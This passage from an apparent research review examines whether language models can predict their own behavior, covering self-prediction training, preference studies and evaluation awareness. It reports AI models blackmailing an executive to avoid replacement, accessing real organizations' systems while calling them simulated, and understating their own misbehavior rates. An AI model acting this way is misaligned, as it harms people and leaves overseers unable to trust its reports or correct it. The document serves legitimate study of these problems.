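An outsider with a copy of the agent's weights could run the copy on 1,000 offers and count the results. This would probably predict the agent's behavior better than the agent's own one-sentence answer, so a fair comparison has to limit computation as well as information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as an AI system learning about its internal states through a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

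They propose this as a stricter alternative to Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires only an accurate report and a causal link between the state and the report. Under the looser definition, a patient who learns that she has a fever by reading a thermometer would count as introspecting.

Comșa and Shanahan gave the example of a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated the test with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for a factual, neutral or crazy sentence. The models nearly always judged the temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures, and no better than chance.

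For predictions of behavior, three comparisons help to rule out other reasons for a correct answer:

- Another model gets the same information and makes the same prediction. If it does equally well, the information alone was enough.
- The model answers the same question about capable AI agents in general. If this predicts its behavior equally well, its answer about itself may contain only general knowledge of AI.
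- Researchers predict the model's behavior from the measured behavior of similar models, without asking any model. If this works very well, the models mostly behave alike, and there is little for a model to know about itself in particular.

### Training a model to predict itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own answers to short questions. They first posted their results in 2024, and much of the later dispute is about how to interpret them.

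In one task, Binder and colleagues asked a model to name the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and it answered "Togo". In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its response to that question would be, and the correct prediction was "o". They asked about a property of the answer because a model could reproduce the answer itself by ignoring the request for a prediction and answering the original question. The model had to predict immediately, without a chain of thought.

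Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, GPT-4o improved from 32.6 to 49.4 percent on tasks it had not been trained on.

Binder and colleagues then trained each model to predict the other, using the same facts that the other had learned about itself. GPT-4o learned from examples of how Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, behaved, and Llama learned from examples of how GPT-4o behaved. The number and mix of examples were the same as in the self-prediction training.

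| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

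The trained models also predicted with some accuracy how often they would give each answer. If a model names "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, a calibrated prediction gives "a" a 70 percent chance of being the second character of its answer. The training examples included only the model's most likely answer to each question, so they contained no information about these percentages. Yet on a task about animals, training Llama on its own behavior reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training it on another model's behavior reduced the error only to 21.3 points.

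Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves internally. When asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the "u" in its later layers, all in one forward pass. They did not study the mechanism directly, but the models' failures fit this explanation. For example, the models struggled to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. *Looking Inward* (2024), the earlier version of the paper, notes that the models tended to fail when the answers were long, and that one forward pass probably can't simulate a long answer. The trained models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would influence them.

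If this explanation is right, a model can simulate a decision this way only if the decision is simple enough to compute in part of one forward pass, leaving some layers to answer the question about it. That would exclude most decisions the purchasing agent reaches after 50,000 tokens of reasoning.

### Similar models as rival predictors

Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o predicts it only because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model is most similar to itself, so it should predict itself best even if it has no special access to itself. They therefore tested whether models predict themselves better than they predict near-identical models.

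They used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and gave them no extra training. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers that started their training. The experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed in a single feature. For each pair, Song and colleagues measured how much more probable the model found the first sentence, $S_1$, than the second, $S_2$:

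$$\Delta = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of very different ones. They had no extra advantage in matching the model's own probabilities, and after accounting for similarity, that match was slightly weaker than expected. All the correlations were weak, and the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

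In a second experiment, models chose between two ways to continue a text, and the result was the same. Some texts were nonsense or random words, so that two models couldn't agree merely because both knew the right answer.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Their result doesn't directly contradict that of Binder and colleagues, whose models predicted themselves poorly before training. But it does show that Binder and colleagues' study lacked a control. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, and the study didn't train a near twin of Llama on Llama's behavior.

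If a near twin predicted a model as well as the model predicts itself, the model could still be simulating itself. A model that predicts itself by internally working out its answer would also predict its twin, because the twin would usually give the same answer. The model's advantage would then come from similarity, but it could still be useful. A company with one AI purchasing agent usually has no near twin of it, so the agent might be the most similar predictor available.

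Lindsey concludes from both studies that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, because they have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned. But he doesn't think this shows that they are aware of their own processing. He prefers to keep "introspection" for access to current internal states, like the concepts he added to Claude's activations. When a model predicts what it would do in some situation, he calls it self-modeling. His term is broader than "self-model" as used here, because it also covers self-simulation. A model could have one of these abilities without the other. For example, it might detect an added concept but have no idea whether it would accept a secret discount.

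### Predicting rates across nine evaluations

The experiments described so far concern short answers and word probabilities. Blandfort and Pawar tested questions closer to those a developer would ask, about how often a model misbehaves. Their nine evaluations cover:

- demographic bias
- knowledge
- giving in when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer
- choosing an answer for points while believing it is wrong
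- misusing tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- blackmail and similar acts
- breaking an airline's policy as its customer service agent
- handing the airline's customers over to a human

They tested twelve entries: six small or mid-size models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation of giving in to a user, each condition is a school subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer on that subject. The model predicts its rate in each condition, and Blandfort and Pawar calculate the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they don't track the measured rates at all. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0.

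The measured rates contain random error, which limits the correlation any predictor could achieve. Suppose a model's true rates vary by about 10 percentage points between subjects, and measuring each rate with 20 questions adds an error of about the same size. Half of the variance in the measured rates is then noise, and even someone who knew the true rates would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, called a noise ceiling, for each model on each evaluation, and excluded cases where it was below 0.71.

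The table shows the average correlations.

| Who predicts | Whose behavior the question is about | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its own | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model | AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model | Its own | Its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The tested model's | The tested model's rates in other conditions | 0.28 |
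| The model | Its own | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model | AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| The other models, averaged | Each one's own | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| No model | None | The other models' measured rates | 0.53 |

Models predicted better when given more information, but not when asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. With the exact test items, their predictions were 0.03 worse when the question was about themselves (95 percent confidence interval: 0.10 worse to 0.03 better). Even with those items, the models' predictions about themselves typically reached only 27 percent of the noise ceiling.

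The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. Part of this difference may arise because averaging reduces random error. But even without averaging, models' answers predicted their own behavior only slightly better than that of other models, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25.

Claude Sonnet 4 may have done better with the measured rates because it is good at reading such records. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read the records of all six. The models predicted themselves no better than they predicted the others (0.24 for themselves and 0.25 for the others).

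### Whether there was anything to know

The best predictor in the table consulted no model at all, but that doesn't by itself show a lack of self-knowledge. If all models find the same subjects hard, their average will predict each of them well, and a model can add little by knowing itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of the reliable variation that is specific to one model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

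where $r$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. If $r$ is 0.83 and $c$ is 0.85, only about 5 percent of the variation is specific to the model.

The share was about 4 percent for knowledge questions and about 97 percent for breaking the airline's policy. A model with privileged access could have shown it most clearly on the airline evaluation, but the average correlation there was only 0.11, even with the test items. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the final test had only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of each conversation, which makes a long interaction hard to forecast even with privileged access.

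The models' answers contained some information that the other models' average lacked. After accounting for that average, predictions made with the test items still correlated with behavior at 0.12. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this correlation may come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

In a preliminary analysis, models also predicted how named models would do on knowledge questions. Their predictions about another model matched their own behavior (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). This resembles the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed, because a model may start working out its own answer when it reads a question, whichever model it is asked to predict. However, models' advantage in predicting themselves on these questions mostly disappeared in the final test.

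### Flattering answers

Asking models about themselves did change their predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description of the test predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when models saw the exact test items. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

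When asked "would you?", a model often states a policy, such as "I would not", and predicts a rate of exactly zero, but when asked about AI agents in general, it estimates a frequency. In one comparison, 72 percent of the models' answers about themselves were zero, compared with 49 percent of their answers to otherwise identical questions about agents in general. Describing the behavior more explicitly could make models more likely to deny it. One Gemini model predicted an average rate of 75 percent for choosing wrong answers for points, but zero when the question described the behavior that way.

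Asking models about AI agents in general isn't always more accurate than asking them about themselves, though. When models saw only a description of that same test, their answers about themselves were on average 2 points too low, while their answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis of flattery after seeing the final results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

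A model that predicts it will behave well may believe what it says, perhaps because it has learned that good assistants never give in to pressure and takes itself to be one. It may also expect to give in and deny it. Blandfort and Pawar tried to make admissions easier by asking models only how many behaviors on a list they would engage in, not which ones. This didn't improve the predictions, but Blandfort and Pawar say their methods can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

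### Larger models and the limits of the study

Frontier models showed no clear advantage over smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for plain self-reports was 0.02 higher for the frontier models, but the confidence interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Given the exact test items, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32, but the frontier models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general.

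Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain evaluations. GPT-5.5, for example, didn't misuse tools in any of the ten test conditions, so it had no differences between conditions to predict. Blandfort and Pawar can't tell whether such a model would behave as well in real use or had recognized the test.

The researchers wrote down thirteen expected outcomes before the final test, and nine held exactly, one held partly and three did not hold. The researchers also acknowledge that all nine evaluations are public, that the reasoning models used only low effort, and that the estimate of what is specific to one model depends on which other models they included. Asking for a single number may also miss conditional knowledge, such as "I give in when the user sounds like an expert".

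### Explanations that help others predict a model

A model may convey more about itself by explaining a decision than by estimating a rate. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, a model might predict that a patient has heart disease and explain which facts mattered. A second model, the observer, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

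They measured the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the observer's accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is $0.09/0.30$, or 30 percent.

The study covered 18 models, five observers and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11 to 37 percent. To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 percent with another model's.

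The advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain. For an observer who is right 70 percent of the time without an explanation, that is about 0.5 to 1.3 more correct predictions per 100. The effect is small, and some of it may come from the written reasoning, which only the model could consult when it explained its answer. However, the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, had an advantage of 1.7 points.

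The result is also open to the similarity objection, because the substitute explanations always came from a different model family. A very similar model might have explained the original model's decisions equally well.

A model's explanation can also mislead. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it avoids intervening when the same number of people would die either way. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that explanation.

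*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that explanations like these are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also warns against judging them from single runs, because models' answers are partly random. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for two models. Even an observer who knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer to every question could have reached a gain of only 91 percent. The actual gain was 34.9 percent, so randomness does not explain most of the shortfall from 100 percent.

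In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their behavior. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 responses when the program's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Training on many such experiments improved models' predictions, including on prompts from a new source. This improvement doesn't by itself show privileged access, since an outsider trained on the same experiments might improve just as much, and Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that it does.

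Three tools for reading a model's activations did not help an outside predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effects of changes to prompts. The tools usually showed both the concept that the change affected and the behavior in question, but almost never showed that one caused the other. Some access to a model's internal states may therefore not be enough to predict its behavior.

### How far the tasks explain the disagreement

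Training explains part of the conflict between these results. Binder and colleagues measured a large self-advantage after training models to predict themselves. Song and colleagues tested models without such training, as did Blandfort and Pawar in their main experiments. Without training, a model might have useful information about its answers but be unable to use it when asked, as with the internal states that Geiping trained models to report.

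The length of the behavior probably matters too. A model may be able to work out the next country in a list in one forward pass, but not to simulate a negotiation. The models in Introspect-Bench that predicted individual words of their own answers had an easier task than a model asked how often it breaks an airline's rules.

The difference between predicting single cases and predicting rates explains less than it might seem to. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, they asked about each item separately and averaged the predictions. For the short evaluations, a model could in principle have simulated each of its answers, but asking it about AI agents in general worked as well as asking it about itself.

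Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage without any special training, which doesn't fully fit the other results. The difference in tasks may again explain this. A model estimating a rate has to work out what it would do in many cases, whereas a model explaining a decision only has to identify what affected that decision, and the observer makes the prediction. But if a very similar model's explanations would have helped the observer just as much, the advantage came from the models' similarity and the results don't conflict.

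A better test would be to train a model and a nearly identical second model on the same records of the first model's behavior, then compare how well each predicts the first model's answers as those answers get longer. If the second model did equally well at every length, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage. If the first model did better on short answers but not on long ones, that would support the idea that it has privileged access to its own behavior because it can simulate itself in a single forward pass.

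## Self-prediction when the situation or the system is new

A model that can't simulate a long decision in one forward pass has to base a quick prediction of it on a self-model, a simpler description of its own behavior. The purchasing agent might have learned from 5,000 past orders that it picks the cheapest approved supplier. That description may be accurate for similar offers but wrong when a supplier offers a secret discount, the case in which the company most needs a prediction.

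### How much past accuracy guarantees

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a predictor learned from and those it is asked about. Let $D_{\text{old}}(s)$ and $D_{\text{new}}(s)$ be the shares of situation $s$ before and after the change. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_s \left| D_{\text{new}}(s) - D_{\text{old}}(s) \right|$$

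The distance between two mixes of situations is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no situation in common. If 30 percent of next quarter's offers are of a kind the agent has never received, and the rest come from the old mix, the distance is 0.3.

As long as the agent's policy and its self-model stay the same, the error rate can't rise by more than this distance:

$$\text{new error} \le \text{old error} + \mathrm{TV}$$

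A self-model that is wrong about 5 percent of the old set of offers could therefore be wrong about as many as 35 percent of the new set. The error rate reaches 35 percent only if the added offers replace ones the self-model always predicted correctly and it gets every added offer wrong.

When the old and new situations don't overlap at all, the distance is 1 and the bound allows an error of 105 percent, so it doesn't limit the error at all. The self-model might still be accurate. For example, an agent that has only bought in dollars may still choose the cheapest approved supplier when prices are in euros. But the self-model's accuracy then depends on whether the old pattern continues, which its past error rate can't guarantee.

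Even a small shift matters when failures are rare. If the prediction "I will follow the rule" was wrong for one offer in 10,000, then at a distance of only 0.001 it could be wrong for as many as 11 in 10,000.

The distance is also hard to measure because few emails repeat word for word. The company would have to sort them into kinds, such as "ordinary quote" and "confidential offer", and compare how common each kind is. The bound then holds only if the self-model is as accurate as before within each kind. That condition fails if next quarter's confidential offers are more persuasive than last quarter's.

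### Errors that build up over a trajectory

To forecast a whole negotiation, a self-model has to get many steps right in a row. If it predicts each step with 99 percent accuracy and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all of 100 steps right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

One error can also cause others. Suppose the self-model wrongly predicts at step 10 that the agent will ask a supplier for a lower price. It then forecasts replies to an email that the agent never sent, and its usual accuracy no longer applies. A long forecast can therefore produce its own distribution shift, even if the first email was ordinary. In the worst case, every step after the first error is wrong too, and the forecast contains about 37 wrong steps on average instead of 1.

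A forecast of which supplier the agent will choose can be more accurate than these figures suggest, because some errors don't change the final order.

### A copy in the wrong situation

Running a copy of the agent avoids the weakness of a learned self-model because the copy uses the actual policy, even on a new kind of offer. But if someone has to invent the supplier's emails, those emails become the source of error instead, and mistakes in them can build up in the same way.

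Blandfort and Pawar tried this approach on their nine evaluations. They had a language model write new scenarios from a description of each situation, ran the tested model on them, and used its behavior to predict what it would do on the original test. This method required the most resources of any in their study, and the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was only 0.14. Asking how AI agents in general would behave, given only a description of the situation, had reached 0.16. Giving the scenario writer the exact test items didn't help (0.11). The method worked well only for blackmail and similar acts, where the correlation was 0.56. Because the same model acted in both the invented and the original scenarios, the two sets probably differed in ways that affected its behavior.

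### New prompts and new kinds of question

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own short answers to six sets of prompts, then tested them on six new sets. The questions about the answers stayed the same, however. A model might learn to predict the second character of its answer when completing sentences from Wikipedia, and then have to predict the second character when continuing a list of animals.

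On longer answers, the models often did no better than always guessing the most common result. They couldn't predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or how long a response would be. GPT-4o had trouble predicting even the third word of its output. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model can't compute a long answer in one forward pass. If so, these failures come from a lack of computation rather than from unfamiliar situations.

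Other failures are harder to explain that way. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests models on facts about themselves and their circumstances, the trained models improved on a token-prediction task that resembled their training, but not consistently on the other tasks. They also showed no clear improvement at coordinating with copies of themselves, deliberately underperforming on a test, or hiding messages in text. Those tasks require more than self-prediction, so they are imperfect tests of it. Still, learning to answer one kind of question about themselves didn't make the models generally better at tasks that depend on self-knowledge.

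Training helped Llama predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5 percent of the time, while guessing would score 50 percent. But GPT-4o, trained on the same Llama behavior, predicted Llama correctly 76.5 percent of the time.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A question about a situation also differs from the situation itself. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and compares the principles a model endorses when asked general questions with the decisions it makes in detailed scenarios.

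How well a model's stated values match its choices depends heavily on how researchers ask about those values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between them in 3,000 dilemmas. They ranked the values from each set of answers. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side both times, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers ignored those answers.

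The change discarded many answers, because between 48 and 100 percent of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model, ended in "equal" or "it depends". When forced to choose, the models had apparently often stated definite preferences where they had weak ones or none. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. Too few clear choices remained to produce a reliable ranking, so the low correlations don't necessarily mean that the models acted against their values.

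A model's stated ranking also works poorly as an instruction. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking into its prompt before the dilemmas, a few models' choices matched the ranking better, but the match often got worse, including for the Claude models tested. Putting the purchasing agent's stated values in its prompt might therefore do little to make it act on them.

The dilemmas are still written questions. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested preferences in tasks less like the original question. Five frontier models ranked possible recipients of donations, and two ways of asking gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 or 0.92. In separate conversations, the models then did other tasks involving the same recipients.

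| Behavior | Relation to stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-liked recipients (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, the reverse in one, no clear effect in two |
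| Complex tasks using tools | No effect found |

The relation was strongest where the task most resembled the original question. Recommending a charity is almost the same as naming a favorite, while solving a problem with tools takes many steps that don't involve the charity. The lack of an effect on tool use isn't a failed self-prediction, because Slama and colleagues never asked the models whether they would work harder for a recipient they preferred. A model could prefer one charity and correctly predict that this wouldn't affect its work.

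Consistent answers don't guarantee matching behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the choices of seven models were consistent enough that a single ranking fitted to some choices predicted about 94 percent of the rest. The paper still reports a gap between the rankings and what the models did.

Another approach is to infer a model's values from its decisions instead of from what it says it values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues do this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They ask a model how likely various outcomes are and what it would decide, then calculate which values would best explain its decisions. This method might show that the purchasing agent treats breaking the supplier rule as equivalent to losing $2,000. That figure could be used to predict how the agent would respond to offers it has never seen, provided that it weighs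 the rule the same way when an offer is secret.

Pressure can widen the gap between what models say they would do and what they do. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents simulated dangerous tools, adds pressures such as scarce resources, and reports that models often choose the dangerous tools. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about these tests, the models almost always denied that they would misuse the tools, and their stated rates of misuse were on average 42 percentage points below their actual rates. Mentioning a deadline to a model only weakly reproduces the pressure of twenty steps of failed attempts as the deadline approaches.

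### Tests and situations a model takes to be real

A hypothetical question is clearly not a real situation, so a model's answer may reflect how it would behave in a test. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for AI agents deliberately taking harmful actions to pursue a goal or avoid replacement. In one scenario, an AI agent managing a fictional company's email discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, which the agent could use for blackmail.

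In one version, the prompt told Claude Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. The table shows the results of 500 runs.

| What the model concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| It was in real use | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not given |

If the model had estimated its blackmail rate from its behavior in apparent tests, it would have arrived at about 6 percent. The rate in the runs it described as real was more than eight times that.

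The comparison doesn't prove that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. The runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so a line of reasoning that made the model take the threat seriously could have led to both the belief and the blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model may not believe the conclusion it writes. However, blackmail rates in the "real" runs resembled those in runs without the added notice, so models may act as if a scenario is real when nobody raises the question.

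### Real systems that models called simulated

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the opposite mistake mattered. Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises, and their prompts stated that they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

Anthropic asked an internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

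The model may have been right that it would stop if it knew the target was real. Anthropic reran the incident from a point where the model had just come across the name of a real company. When the researchers inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, it backed off every time. Without that statement, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the reruns, because it usually found reasons to reject the conclusion that the target was real. The prediction therefore failed as a guide to what the model would do when the target was real.

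A model answering in advance may also overestimate how well it would recognize such a situation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of another model, Claude Mythos 5, each piece of output from its incident separately. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real after about 1 percent of its actions. The copies saw the same evidence but not the long record of work that preceded it. The purchasing agent also lacks such a record when someone asks it in advance whether it would spot a forbidden offer.

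Even a correct prediction of what Mythos 5 would say about its surroundings might not have been enough to predict what it would do. When it was about to commit to a harmful plan, stronger evidence that the situation was real raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It went ahead with the plan in about 45 percent of reruns either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from following its original route.

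The timing of reminders also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only certain systems were in scope for the task. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, and in 55, 45 and 40 percent when one, two or three of its own turns, respectively, came in between. When a manager asks about the supplier rule, the model reads the rule just before answering, but a working agent may have read it hundreds of steps before it gets the tempting offer.

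It isn't clear how sincere Mythos 5's statements were. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when promised that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13 percent otherwise. Some of its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic had earlier said the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models said they believed.

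Better tests can only partly solve the problem. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would mistake a real system for a simulated one.

### When the system changes

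The system may change even if the situations stay the same. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that builds its prompts, calls its tools and manages its memory. A company can change the purchasing agent's policy without changing the model's weights, for example by giving it a tool that compares prices automatically. If the manager asks the bare model in a chat window how it would handle an offer, the answer comes from a different system from the one that places orders.

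A system's behavior can change during a task because its memory changes. When a text gets too long, software often replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic found that, shortly before one compaction in the Mythos 5 incident, the model almost never acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Just afterwards, it did so in about 40 percent of answers. The weights were the same, but the model was working from a different record of what it had done.

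A change of policy adds its own term to the earlier bound. If the new version would act differently in a share $c$ of the new situations, then

$$\text{new error} \le \text{old error} + \mathrm{TV} + c$$

If the old error is 5 percent, the distance is 0.3 and the decision changes in 10 percent of cases, an unchanged self-model could be wrong up to 45 percent of the time.

A self-prediction can avoid this extra error if it changes along with the policy. Binder and colleagues tested whether this happens in a GPT-4o they had already trained to predict itself. They trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, such as naming the next country in a list. None of the prompts were about the model's own behavior. On other prompts where this training changed GPT-4o's answer, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent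 of the time.

GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones. These results would be expected if the models simulate their answers, because the simulation would use the same weights as the behavior and change with them. But most of the predictions were wrong, and they were about properties of short answers. This test also lacked a near-identical model for comparison.

### Training a model on its own record

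A developer could try to keep a self-model up to date by measuring the system's behavior and training the system on the results. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four open models. They used yes-or-no questions about 151 kinds of behavior, with "yes" endorsing the behavior in some questions and "no" endorsing it in others. They measured the gap between a model's endorsement rates on the two types of question, which differs a lot between models. For example, a model that endorses a behavior 80 percent of the time when that means saying "yes", and 50 percent of the time when it means saying "no", has a gap of 0.3.

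Each training example gave the model several questions of one kind and had it predict how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's measured rate. Blandfort and Pawar then tested the models on 40 kinds of behavior left out of training. The first two numeric columns show the correlation between a model's predicted gaps and its measured gaps.

| Model | Before training | After training | Predictions after training against the original behavior | Change in the gap |
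|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Training made all four models better at predicting their own behavior, but it also changed that behavior. Llama's gap moved by 27 percentage points. A developer who compared a trained model's predictions only with the original record would be testing them against behavior the model might no longer have. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

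Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. The table fits that description poorly, since Llama's predictions match its new behavior better than its old behavior. Qwen's predictions do match its old behavior better. Blandfort and Pawar also suggest that predictions come closer to the training target when the behavior changes less, but DeepSeek's behavior changed least and its predictions had the weakest match. With only four models, the figures show that training can move the target, but not how the size of that movement affects accuracy.

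The improvements were also narrow. On the test of demographic bias, Gemma's correlation between self-reported and measured behavior rose by 0.41. But a prediction based only on other models' behavior also improved by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical, so the gain specific to Gemma was 0.29. The same calculation gives gains of between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three models. No model improved consistently across the other evaluations, and some got worse. On the test of how often models would give in to a user who wrongly disputed an answer, Gemma's correlation fell from −0.11 to −0.34 and Llama's from 0 to −0.24.

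In a separate experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models as Binder and colleagues had, using 30,000 example questions, each about a property of the model's answer to a single prompt. The table compares the models' accuracy on such questions with the correlations for their reports of general tendencies.

| Model | Single-prompt accuracy | Correlation for general self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
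| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Llama's ability to estimate how often it misbehaves had barely changed, although a developer who saw only the first column might conclude that it had become much better at predicting its own behavior. This finding is compatible with Binder and colleagues' results, which concerned only single answers.

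### Whether broader training would help

One reply is that the training was too limited. These models were trained for only one round on one kind of question, whereas people learn about themselves from years of varied experience. A model trained on thousands of behaviors, with repeated measurement, might learn a general way to work out its own tendencies instead of memorizing them.

Repeated training addresses only part of this. After each round, the developer could measure the changed model's rates and use them as the next training targets. If the behavior changed less each time, the predictions would eventually match it. But the model might then predict its rates accurately for every kind of offer in its training and still be unable to predict how it would respond to a new kind.

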